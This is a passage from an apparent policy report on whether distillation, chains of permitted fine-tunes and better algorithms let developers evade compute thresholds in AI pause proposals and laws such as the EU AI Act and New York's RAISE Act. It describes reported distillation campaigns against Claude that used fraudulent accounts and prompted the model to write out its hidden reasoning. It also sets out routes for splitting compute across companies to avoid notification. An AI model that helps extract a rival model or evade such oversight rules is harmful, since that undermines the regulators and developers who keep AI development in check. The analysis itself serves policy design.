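### How much compute distillation saves

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing an older model can cut the compute needed for a new one by up to about ten times. They rely on experiments from 2018 to 2023:

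- TinyBERT was 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, Google's BERT, and DistilBERT was 40% smaller.
- Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from the answers of ChatGPT and GPT-4, used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute.
- MiniMA's developers distilled it from Llama 2 7B with 50 times less compute.
- In the MiniLLM experiments, the best distilled models matched undistilled ones with 60% less compute.
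- A kickstarted agent with several teachers, each an expert in one task, matched an agent trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. It ended up 42.2% better.

These figures measure different things. A student 7.5 times smaller than its teacher cuts compute by a factor of 7.5 only if it performs as well as the teacher and is trained on as much data. Of the language-model results, only MiniLLM's clearly compares compute at equal performance, and its 60% reduction is a factor of 2.5. The tenfold figure is better read as an upper limit. Pistillo and Villalobos also cite work on "reincarnation", in which a new reinforcement-learning agent reuses what an older one learned. This cut compute by a factor of 10 to 15 when the aim was to match the old agent, but only by a factor of two to five when the aim was to surpass it.

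Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, ran a much more systematic test. They trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and compared the students with models of the same size that had learned from ordinary text. Distillation helped, but only up to a certain amount of student compute, which was higher for larger students. Beyond that point, ordinary training did as well or better. Improving the teacher past some level of ability also made the student worse, apparently because the student could no longer imitate it.

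They also found that distillation saves no compute overall if the developer has to train a teacher just to make one student. With the same total compute, ordinary training always produced a better model. The saving comes entirely from compute that somebody has already used to train a teacher. That would limit the use of distillation if teachers were scarce, but dozens of large models would already exist when a pause began.

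The evidence on reasoning is less settled. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model beat a model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning alone. It suggests that small models can't discover good reasoning strategies on their own but can imitate them. However, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning improved reasoning more than distillation did in Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, and again at 32 billion. The choice of questions seems to matter a great deal. The smallest model gained from distillation when the teacher worked through a harder set of problems, but not with two other sets.

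How much a student learns also depends on how its teacher reasons. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compared two teachers with almost identical accuracy, 58.98% and 58.92%, the second of which had learned to reason more briefly. The first teacher's student reached 58.96%, but the second's reached only 56.88%. *Validity-Calibrated Reasoning Distillation* (2026) adds that a stronger teacher sometimes proposes a worse next step than the student would have taken, and a student that copies whole solutions learns those bad steps too.

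A reasonable estimate is that a student trained from scratch performs like an ordinary model trained with 2.5 to ten times as much compute, and that this multiple shrinks as the student's own training gets longer. Under the MIRI draft, a student just below the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP might perform like an ordinary model trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, which was trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, falls inside that range.

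### A worked example

Busbridge and colleagues divide the compute behind a distilled model into three parts. In the notation of the 6ND formula, the total is roughly:

C = 6 × N(student) × D(student) + 2 × N(teacher) × D(student) + 6 × N(teacher) × D(teacher)

The first term is the student's training. The second is running the teacher to produce a prediction for every token the student learns from, and the third is the teacher's original training.

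Llama 3 405B is a useful example of a teacher because its weights are public and its training compute, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is far above the MIRI draft's ban threshold. A developer could train a new 8-billion-parameter student on the teacher's full probabilities for 2 trillion tokens, or have the teacher write 1 billion tokens of worked solutions and fine-tune an existing 70-billion-parameter model on them.

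| What the rule counts | New 8B student, full probabilities (FLOP) | Existing 70B model, written solutions (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| The student's run only | 9.6 × 10²² | 4.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Also the teacher's work for the student | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Also the teacher's original training | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

The 8B student needs a licence if only its own training run counts. If the teacher's compute counts too, the project exceeds the ban threshold, because running a 405-billion-parameter model over 2 trillion tokens takes about 17 times as much compute as training the student. The draft as written probably doesn't count the teacher's compute as training, because the teacher's parameters don't change.

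The 70B project is the more worrying one. Its training run uses about 4% of the draft's free tier, so the developer wouldn't need to get approval for it or report it. Sixteen H100s could finish it in seven or eight hours at the speed MIRI's researchers assume. Including the teacher model's compute raises the total to an eighth of the free tier. The table leaves out the 70B model's own pre-training, which a cumulative rule would add. DeepSeek's results suggest that a run this short can noticeably improve a model's reasoning, though it can't give the model broad new knowledge.

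### The 2026 campaigns

The best-known recent cases of distillation between companies involve Chinese developers and American models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Further accusations followed in June and September.

| Disclosed | Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the company sought, according to Anthropic |
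|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading of answers for reinforcement learning |
| February 2026 | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | Nearly 29 million | Claude's capabilities in general |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | 151 million | Reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 |

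The June figure comes from a letter to American senators. It covers April to June and about 25,000 fake accounts, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). The September figure comes from a wider disclosure that named seven companies, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). It may include the exchanges counted in the June figure.

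Some of the February details are relevant to how a pause would work. Anthropic hides much of Claude's internal reasoning, so DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The developer of a student model can evidently switch to a better teacher model almost immediately, without access to its weights.

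In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI made a much stronger claim in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and calls distillation the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement". It also calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because the figure leaves out the cost of the data.

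The advisory's evidence on DeepSeek includes a list of models that the company supposedly distilled to train V3 and R1. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. They could have contributed to later versions, but not to the original models, whose low cost drew so much attention.

No published measurement shows how much the campaigns improved any model. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector. Anthropic said that rapid Chinese progress depended "in significant part" on extracted capabilities, but it didn't publish a measurement. It also has a commercial interest in the matter and has long supported export controls. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026),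 published in the state newspaper *Global Times*, isn't neutral either. It quotes a rebuttal from Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who calls distillation a widely used compression technique and the accusations a product of anxiety about losing technological dominance.

The numbers are consistent with a small effect. The advisory's phrase "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" suggests very roughly a thousand tokens per exchange. At that rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would total 150 million tokens, while a large model is pre-trained on trillions. Even Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would equal only about 1% of Llama 3 405B's training text. If reinforcement learning improves reasoning more than distillation, as *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* found, the companies could have obtained much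 of the benefit without Claude.

But counting tokens probably understates the effect. Developers use this kind of data in post-training, where they select it carefully and a small amount has a large effect. The worked example above used 1 billion tokens, and the larger campaigns collected many times that. DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers, and a grader can shape a whole course of reinforcement learning while producing very little text. Measuring the gain would require training two versions of the same model, with and without the extracted data, and comparing them. Until someone does this, the campaigns are good evidence that developers will put great effort into using a rival's model as a teacher, but we can't infer much from them about how much capability developers gain.

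### Can repeated rounds go beyond the teacher?

If a pause works, nobody trains a new large teacher model. Distillation might only spread the abilities that existed when the pause began, without advancing the frontier. That spread would still matter, because more developers could run capable models cheaply, and Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

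The scaling law that Busbridge and colleagues fitted somewhat supports this view. As a student gets larger and trains for longer, its prediction error approaches the teacher's and levels off there. Some students in the study outperformed their teachers, so the limit isn't strict, but a student doesn't seem able to keep improving through imitation alone.

To improve the model further, the developer needs information that the teacher doesn't have, which an automatic checker can provide. A program can test whether code runs correctly or a mathematical answer is right. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual cycle: a model generates many attempts, a checker scores them, training makes the better ones more likely, and the developer often distils the successful reasoning into a cheaper model. In one of its examples, four attempts at a question score 1, 0, 0.5 and 1. The average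 is 0.625, so training makes the two attempts that scored 1 more likely, the one that scored 0.5 slightly less likely, and the one that scored 0 much less likely.

Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in a hundred attempts. If it makes 500 attempts, it has a better than 99% chance of solving it at least once. A student trained on the successful attempts may solve such problems half the time, and it can serve as the teacher for a harder set. The developer can repeat this without training a large model.

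It isn't clear that the cycle can solve problems on which the model's success rate is zero. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) cites research suggesting that reinforcement learning is largely bounded by what the pre-trained model could already do. Reinforcement learning made models more accurate on a single attempt, but the original models did as well or better over many attempts. On this account, the rounds make rare successes common but let the model solve few new problems. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, can transfer reasoning that the student didn't have, and a pause would cut off the supply of stronger models.

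This is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because reliability is a large part of capability. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 50-step task about once in 200 tries. At 99% per step, it will succeed about 60% of the time. The second model can do a job that the first can't, even though it can't do any individual step that was impossible before. So repeated rounds probably could advance the frontier during a pause, at least in fields such as programming and mathematics where a program can check the work. How far they could go with a fixed set of base models is an open question.

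The rounds use compute, though mostly of a kind that the MIRI draft doesn't count as training. With Llama 3 405B, 500 attempts at a problem, each 10,000 tokens long, take about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. About 2,500 problems would use 10²² FLOP, as much as the largest exempt training run. An undeclared cluster would need at least a week for each round, and probably several weeks, because chips generate text less efficiently than they train. The hardware limit would therefore slow this plan more than the training limit.

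A developer could also make its own teachers in permitted runs, training several specialists below 10²² FLOP each and distilling them all into one student, much as the kickstarting experiment used several expert teachers. This is another way to split a run, but not a very good one. For students above 10 billion parameters with a large compute budget, Busbridge and colleagues found that it is best to divide the compute about equally between training the teacher, running it and training the student. If a rule covered only the student's run, it would miss about two-thirds of the total, but the student would still be worse than a model trained in one ordinary run with the same total compute. Restarting from checkpoints hides far more compute without making the model worse.

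### Writing the teacher into the rule

Drafters could count the compute used to generate training data, as Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act does. In the worked example, this would move the 8B student from the licensed tier to above the ban threshold, but it would add little to the 70B project's total, because a billion tokens of solutions take so little compute to write. The rule would also be hard to apply when the teacher belongs to another company, because the student's developer may not know how many parameters the teacher has, and so can't calculate how much compute each answer took.

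Another option is to count some of the teacher's training compute toward the student's total. If the rule counts all of it, every student of Llama 3 405B exceeds the ban's threshold, including a hobbyist's fine-tune on a few hundred of its answers. If the rule divides the compute among all the students, a developer can shrink each share by training more students. With a hundred students, each share would be 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below the threshold.

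Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a simpler version, which is to lower the threshold by the factor that distillation saves. With a tenfold saving, the EU's threshold for distilled models would be 10²⁴ FLOP and the American one 10²⁵. If the MIRI draft were changed in the same way, its ban would start at 10²³ FLOP for student models and its free tier would end at 10²¹. Both projects in the worked example would keep their present status. The 8B student would be 4% below the lowered ban threshold, and the 70B fine-tune would use less than half the compute allowed by the lowered free tier. A single multiplier is too crude, because the real saving depends on the teacher, the student and the skill.

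They also propose regulating any distilled model whose teacher is above the threshold, however little compute the student used. This would also cover a developer that trains a large teacher, never releases it, and sells only a small student. Under a pause, training that teacher would already be illegal, but a large model that inspectors had approved for a use such as medicine could still be used to teach a general-purpose model.

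New York briefly had a rule like this. The original RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a frontier model as one that had used more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of compute. It also covered any model made by "applying knowledge distillation" to a model above those thresholds, if the student's compute cost more than $5 million.

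The wording had several gaps. It counted only the cost of the final training run, and $5 million would pay for about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming H100s that cost $3 an hour and run at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. The 8B student in the worked example would cost only around $200,000. The definition covered only supervised learning, so it would have missed a student that learned by reinforcement learning with the large model as its grader, which is one of the things Anthropic says DeepSeek did with Claude. It also left out any student that was not smaller than the teacher or did not have "similar or equivalent capabilities". The teacher had to be a frontier model of the first kind, so a model trained from another student was not covered.

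The March 2026 amendments to New York's RAISE Act deleted its distillation clause along with the $100 million test, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms. The law firm Burgher Gray had criticized the clause in January as a "knowledge distillation trap" in *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Under the replacement text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a small model distilled from a frontier model is outside the act unless its own compute exceeds 10²⁶ operations.

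Congress has treated distillation as theft. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously advanced a bill called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, and a White House memorandum designated foreign distillation campaigns a national security threat. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, supports the bill but objects that its definition of model extraction is too broad and relies heavily on violations of companies' terms of service. Treating distillation as theft would do little for a pause in any case, because a developer that distils its own model, or a model with public weights and a permissive licence, hasn't stolen anything.

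Any rule that depends on the teacher's identity faces the objection that model-generated text is widespread and its origin is hard to prove. A correct solution to an algebra problem looks much the same whoever wrote it, especially after the developer has filtered and reworded it. Developers may also get the text indirectly. ClawBeat's summary of the September disclosure mentions companies buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from resellers, and *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes that trade as harder to stop than direct attacks. Any developer that collects recent web pages will also pick up some text from large models unintentionally, so a rule covering every model trained on a larger model's outputs would, read literally, cover almost every new language model.

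Drafters could limit the rule to developers who knowingly train on a large model's outputs, and require them to record their own model's lineage, including where its training data came from. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors could check that record against the data for any run above 10²² FLOP. The 70B project is far too small to report, so they would have nothing to check. An exemption for text from the open web would protect innocent developers, but someone could then post a teacher model's solutions on a public website and collect them again as web text.

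## Can permitted fine-tunes add up to a prohibited model?

A developer can start from a finished model, either its own or one that another company has published, and fine-tune it repeatedly, keeping each round within the rules. Mathematically, this resembles splitting one training run into several, because fine-tuning and pre-training use the same procedure. It is often easier to do legally, because most drafters have treated fine-tuning as too minor to regulate.

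### Why most rules leave fine-tuning alone

Fine-tuning is so common and cheap that reviewing every fine-tune would be impractical. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos found more than a million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama. A fine-tune typically costs less than 1% as much as the original pre-training, and sometimes less than 0.01%.

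Fine-tuning also tends to change a model's behaviour more than its general ability. Companies use it to make a model follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests or adopt a house style. In experiments cited by Pistillo and Villalobos, it mostly strengthened mechanisms the model already had. Fine-tuning can produce large gains, but usually in narrow fields. Google's Minerva, for example, became much better at mathematics after it was fine-tuned on mathematical text using less than 10% of the original training compute.

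One exception is UL2R, a technique that changes the prediction task a model trains on. It drastically improved performance using only 0.1% to 1% as much compute as pre-training. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, add that even a tiny fine-tune can make a model misbehave in unexpected ways. This is a serious problem for product safety, but less so for a pause, which is meant to limit what models can do.

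### How reinforcement learning weakened the case

When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training used 90% to 99% of training compute, according to a 2025 essay by Epoch AI with contributors from Google DeepMind. Developers have since added reasoning training, a kind of post-training that relies heavily on reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through problems at length before answering.

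The gains per FLOP can be very large. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and its reasoning model o1 scored 77%. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, the score rose from 50% to 95%. Epoch AI guesses that training o1 to reason took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that the same compute spent on more pre-training would have made almost no difference. This comparison is somewhat uncertain because OpenAI hasn't confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o, and because o1 spends longer reasoning when it answers.

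DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a clearer case. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. This used about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training.

Epoch AI estimates that the compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. The faster rate can't last, because a developer who started with reasoning training at a tenth of its pre-training compute would use equal amounts for both within about half a year. From then on, reasoning training could grow only about as fast as the developer's total compute, though it could plausibly become the larger share. Erben and colleagues point out that DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models to have shared details of how it divided its compute,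 so outsiders can't check this well.

Post-training is therefore no longer too small to matter. A rule that exempts it might now exempt the half of a developer's training that adds the most ability per FLOP.

### Four places to draw the line

To separate ordinary fine-tuning from disguised retraining, Pistillo and Villalobos propose ignoring fine-tuning compute until it exceeds 15% of the compute used to train the model, and then counting it toward the legal threshold.

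The figure comes from the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022. According to this law, a model's test loss (its prediction error on text it hasn't seen) falls roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. Loss measurements vary by about 1%, so Pistillo and Villalobos look for a drop of 2%, which is large enough to be about 95% sure that the model has really improved. The compute needed for that drop is:

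(new compute ÷ old compute)^(−0.15) = 0.98

new compute ÷ old compute = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is an increase of 14.4%, which they round up to 15%.

This derivation leaves out a constant in Chinchilla's formula, about 1.69, which represents the unpredictability of text itself and can't be reduced by more training. For the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, more training could reduce only about an eighth of the total loss. With the constant included, 15% more compute lowers the loss by about 0.3%, and a 2% drop takes roughly three times the compute. The 15% line is therefore much stricter than the smallest detectable improvement in loss would justify. It may still be too loose for reinforcement learning, which can transform a model's reasoning with less than 15% more compute.

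**The European one-third test.** Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the legal provider of the modified model, and takes on a provider's duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3 405B, that would mean training on more than about 5.2 trillion additional tokens.

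The Commission made the limit relative to treat small and large models equally. Training a large model on a given amount of text takes more compute than training a small one, so a fixed limit would allow much less new data for the large model. Modifiers who can't find out or estimate the original compute must use a fixed limit instead. That limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model counts as a systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP otherwise.

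A relative limit allows a lot of compute for modifying a very large model. A third of Llama 3 405B's training compute is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a company could use more compute to modify that model than the EU's systemic-risk threshold and still not become a provider.

The one-third test doesn't seem to have changed in 2026. The law firm update Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to April 2026 in one place and to 18 July 2026 in another. The July date is exactly a year after the Commission issued them, so this is probably a slip and not a sign of a new version. The AI Office did publish a Q&A document in 2026. CADE's summary, *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, says the document explains how duties can shift with the level of modification and with control over the resulting system, but the summary mentions no new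 figure. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission hadn't committed to updating its main compute threshold either.

Under California's vetoed SB 1047, fine-tuning a model already trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have created a new regulated model if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ more operations and cost over $10 million. Less fine-tuning would have produced a "covered model derivative", a separate category. The compute line was 30% of the bill's main threshold, close to the EU's third, but it would have stayed the same however large the original model was.

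**The MIRI draft.** The draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP for each post-training run is also a fixed amount, but 300 times lower than California's.

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning exceeds some of these limits but not others. It used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, a fifth of the pre-training compute of its base model, DeepSeek-V3. The MIRI limit would have prohibited a single run of that size. It is also above 15% of the base model's compute (4.5 × 10²³), so Pistillo and Villalobos would count it toward the model's total, although that total would have been far below any threshold in force. It is well below a third (10²⁴), so another company could have performed the same reinforcement learning on DeepSeek's published weights without becoming a provider under the EU's test.

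### The arithmetic of a chain

With a relative limit, everything depends on which model each new step is compared with. Suppose that a rule permits modifications of up to a third, and compares each one with the model just before it. The first step multiplies the total compute by 4/3. The next may use a third of this larger total, so it multiplies the compute by 4/3 again. After eight steps:

(4/3)⁸ ≈ 9.99

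The developer has multiplied the compute tenfold without taking a step that exceeds the limit. With steps of 15%, it takes seventeen:

1.15¹⁷ ≈ 10.8

The later steps are large. In the chain of thirds, the eighth modification alone uses about 2.5 times as much compute as training the original model.

If the rule compares each step with the original model, the limit on each step stays the same, so the total grows by at most a fixed amount each time. A tenfold increase then takes 27 steps of a third of the original, or 60 steps of 15%. If the rule also adds the steps together before comparing them with the original, the developer must stop once their total reaches the limit for a single step.

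| How the rule measures a step | Steps of one third needed for tenfold compute | Steps of 15% needed for tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|
| Against the model just before it | 8 | 17 |
| Against the original model, one step at a time | 27 | 60 |
| Added to earlier steps, against the original model | Not possible; total stops at 1.33 times | Not possible; total stops at 1.15 times |

Compute grows more slowly under a fixed limit. Under the MIRI draft, ten post-training runs of 10²³ FLOP each would add 10²⁴ FLOP, which would double the compute of a model that started at the draft's ban threshold but add less than 3% to Llama 3 405B's. An extra 3% of pre-training would hardly matter, but 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning is more than DeepSeek used to produce R1-Zero.

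Each of those ten runs would need inspectors' approval, and inspectors would probably notice ten requests for the same model. A developer who wanted to avoid seeking approval would have to keep each run below 10²² FLOP. Matching R1-Zero's reinforcement learning would take about sixty such runs, or about 14 months on 16 H100s at the speed MIRI's researchers assume.

### Which method the rules require

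Pistillo and Villalobos clearly intend the strictest method. They would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% "in one instance or in the aggregate", so a series of seventeen 15% steps would exceed the limit at the second step. The other texts vary, and the answer sometimes depends on whether the same developer makes all the changes.

| Text | One developer makes successive changes | Different developers take turns |
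|---|---|---|
| 15% rule | Adds all fine-tuning and compares it with the original compute | Wording seems to cover this, but nobody has the job of keeping count |
| EU guidelines | Treat everything since pre-training began as one model | Test each modification; no rule for adding them up |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Line of 3 × 10²⁵ for fine-tuning; unclear whether rounds add up | Same |
| MIRI draft | Limit applies to each run; unclear whether runs on the same weights add up | Same |

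The European rule is strict for a single developer. The Commission treats all later work by the original provider, or by anyone acting on its behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle, whether it happens before or after release. A developer therefore can't stop counting compute by releasing a half-trained model.

The Commission considered a looser approach. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) would have treated a provider's own modification as a distinct model once it used about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the duties on systemic risk. Developers could then have argued that a distinct model starts with a fresh compute count. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), which compares the two versions, confirms that the final test applies only to other companies downstream.

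A model can pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP without anyone having to notify the Commission if a second company continues the training. Suppose that company A trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If A continues training with another 2.9 × 10²⁴, the total comes to 1.19 × 10²⁵ and A must notify the Commission. If company B downloads the weights and does the same additional training instead, B has used less than a third of the original compute, so it isn't presumed to be a provider and doesn't have to notify the Commission.

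A third company could then continue from B's model. The guidelines set the limit at a third of the training compute of the "original model", which could mean either A's model or the one the new company downloaded. If it means the downloaded model, eight companies in a row could take the total to nearly 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it means A's model, they could reach 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The consultation draft would have covered company B. Hacker and Holweg describe a second test in the draft, under which a modifier would also have become a provider if the combined compute of the original model and the modification crossed 10²⁵ for the first time. They supported the test because it would stop companies from avoiding the systemic-risk duties by dividing development among themselves. The section on modifiers in the final version has no such test.

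The Commission still has some ways to respond. The one-third threshold is only an indicator, and a modifier becomes a provider by significantly changing the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could also use its power to designate the model as posing a systemic risk. Under an annex to the guidelines, the compute used to train existing weights counts toward the total for a model built on them, so if B does become a provider, it must include A's compute. But the Commission can only act if somebody notices the model, and B has no duty to announce it.

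When weights are public, such a chain can form without anyone planning it. One group improves a model and publishes it, and another builds on the result without knowing the first group's compute budget.

### How far a chain can go

A chain of fine-tunes has diminishing returns, like any long training run. By the simple formula behind the 15% rule, multiplying compute by ten lowers the loss by about 29%. Lowering it by another 29% takes a further tenfold increase, which means adding 90 times the original compute. Fine-tuning also leaves the model the same size, so the same parameters have to fit more and more text.

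Developers still train models far past the most efficient point. The European Commission's guidelines list several small models to justify their thresholds, including one with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens. That is 60,000 tokens per parameter, compared with about 39 for Llama 3 405B. The smaller model's developer evidently thought the extra training was worth paying for, probably because small models are cheap to run.

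Forgetting is another limit. A model trained only on new material tends to get worse at what it learned before, because the same parameters store both. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden et al., 2025) notes that a modification can narrow a model's abilities so much that it may no longer count as general-purpose. Developers usually limit forgetting by mixing some of the old data into the new. If a quarter of the text is old, a quarter of the compute goes to retaining old abilities. Forgetting mostly affects specialised fine-tunes, though. A developer who is really continuing pre-training in instalments would use a broad mixture of text in every round, so the model would forget little.

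Starting from somebody else's finished model has its own drawback. Developers normally end training by making smaller and smaller adjustments to the model. To teach it much more, the next developer has to make larger adjustments again, which makes the model worse for a while before it improves.

Reinforcement learning depends heavily on the quality of the base model. Epoch AI says reasoning training yields high returns only once a strong base exists, and Erben and colleagues likewise describe extensive pre-training as a prerequisite for advanced post-training. This fits the earlier finding that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model's rare successes common. A cap on pre-training would therefore also limit what fine-tuning could achieve if nobody had yet trained a large model, but a real pause would begin with dozens of strong base models already in circulation.

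Memory may be the tighter constraint for a developer on undeclared hardware. Ordinary full training takes about 16 bytes per parameter to hold the weights, the adjustments to them and the training algorithm's records. The 1,280 gigabytes on 16 H100s are enough for a model of roughly 70 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion, would need more than 10,000 gigabytes. A developer could reduce the memory needed with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. LoRA works well for many fine-tunes, but it is less suited to teaching a model large amounts of new material.

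So a chain of permitted fine-tunes is a poor way to give a model the breadth of knowledge of a much larger one, but a better way to make an already strong model reason, write code or act as an agent more reliably. Those three abilities are among the ones a pause would be meant to hold back.

### What adding everything up would do to open models

Counting all the compute in a chain of fine-tunes would stop developers from using the chain to get around the limit, but a crude version of the rule would also block much harmless work. If the compute used to train Llama 3 405B counted toward every fine-tune of it, the MIRI draft would ban them all, even one that only taught the model Welsh.

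Drafters could avoid this by counting only the compute developers add after the pause begins. They would also have to total that compute along each model's line of descent, not across the whole family of models. Suppose 80,000 hobbyists each fine-tune the same model with 10¹⁹ FLOP. Together they have used 8 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times the MIRI draft's post-training limit, but each resulting model has received only 10¹⁹. The total matters only if the hobbyists build on one another's versions or merge them.

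Keeping the count would be harder. A person who downloads the ninth version of a model would need to know how much compute went into the other eight, and some of their makers may be anonymous or never have measured it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* defends the one-third test partly on these grounds, saying that modifiers should become providers only in exceptional circumstances so that most developers can build on existing models without an excessive burden. Modifiers who do become providers only have to document their own modification, not the whole model.

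Companies could pass the information along by contract. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) lists terms that a model's owner might put in a licence, such as audit rights, a duty to provide documentation and limits on fine-tuning, but warns that they could cause problems for open models. To qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemptions, a licence must let anyone modify the model freely, and making every user report or submit to audits would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

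Pistillo and Villalobos answer that their 15% rule would spare ordinary users because reaching 15% would cost them too much. At the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations, training a model costs about $100 million, so 15% is around $15 million, which only large organisations can afford. This argument works for the law they were writing about, but less well for a pause with a much lower threshold. For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, 15% would cost about $300,000 at $3 an hour for each H100, which a university laboratory or a small company could afford.

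A regulator could instead look at what a modification does. Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third test but add a short, structured risk assessment, so that a small fine-tune could still make its developer a provider if it created a major danger. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest testing the original and modified models and measuring how far their abilities or individual answers differ. They say there is no objective point at which a modified model becomes a new one, and leave policymakers to choose one. A behavioural test has the same weakness as a compute limit if it compares each version only with the one before. A model could change a great deal over eight rounds without changing much in any of them, so the tester would need to keep the original model and compare every later version with it.

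## Can compute be moved into work that the rules do not count?

If a developer splits a run, distils a teacher model or chains fine-tunes, a complete enough count would still include the compute used. But if a new algorithm halves the compute needed for some ability, a developer can train a stronger model under the same limit without splitting or hiding anything, and rules about adding up runs won't prevent this. Developers can also shift compute from training to answering questions, or move it into runs that the rules exempt because of their purpose.

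### Better methods under a fixed limit

Most estimates from the early 2020s put the efficiency gain for language models at two and a half to three times a year. Newer measurements show AI progress speeding up, but they don't isolate efficiency. OpenAI recently published the prediction error of 13 base models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculated that the error had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the previous four years. Larger runs also lower the error, so the efficiency gain can't be worked out without knowing how much compute each model used. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on a broad capability index had grown almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before, but converting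 that into an efficiency gain would also require knowing the compute used.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, and some used considerably less. They included models that had advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the statement, adds that McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in ability to better algorithms and expected progress to speed up as AI does more of the research. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, reports that McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes post-training.

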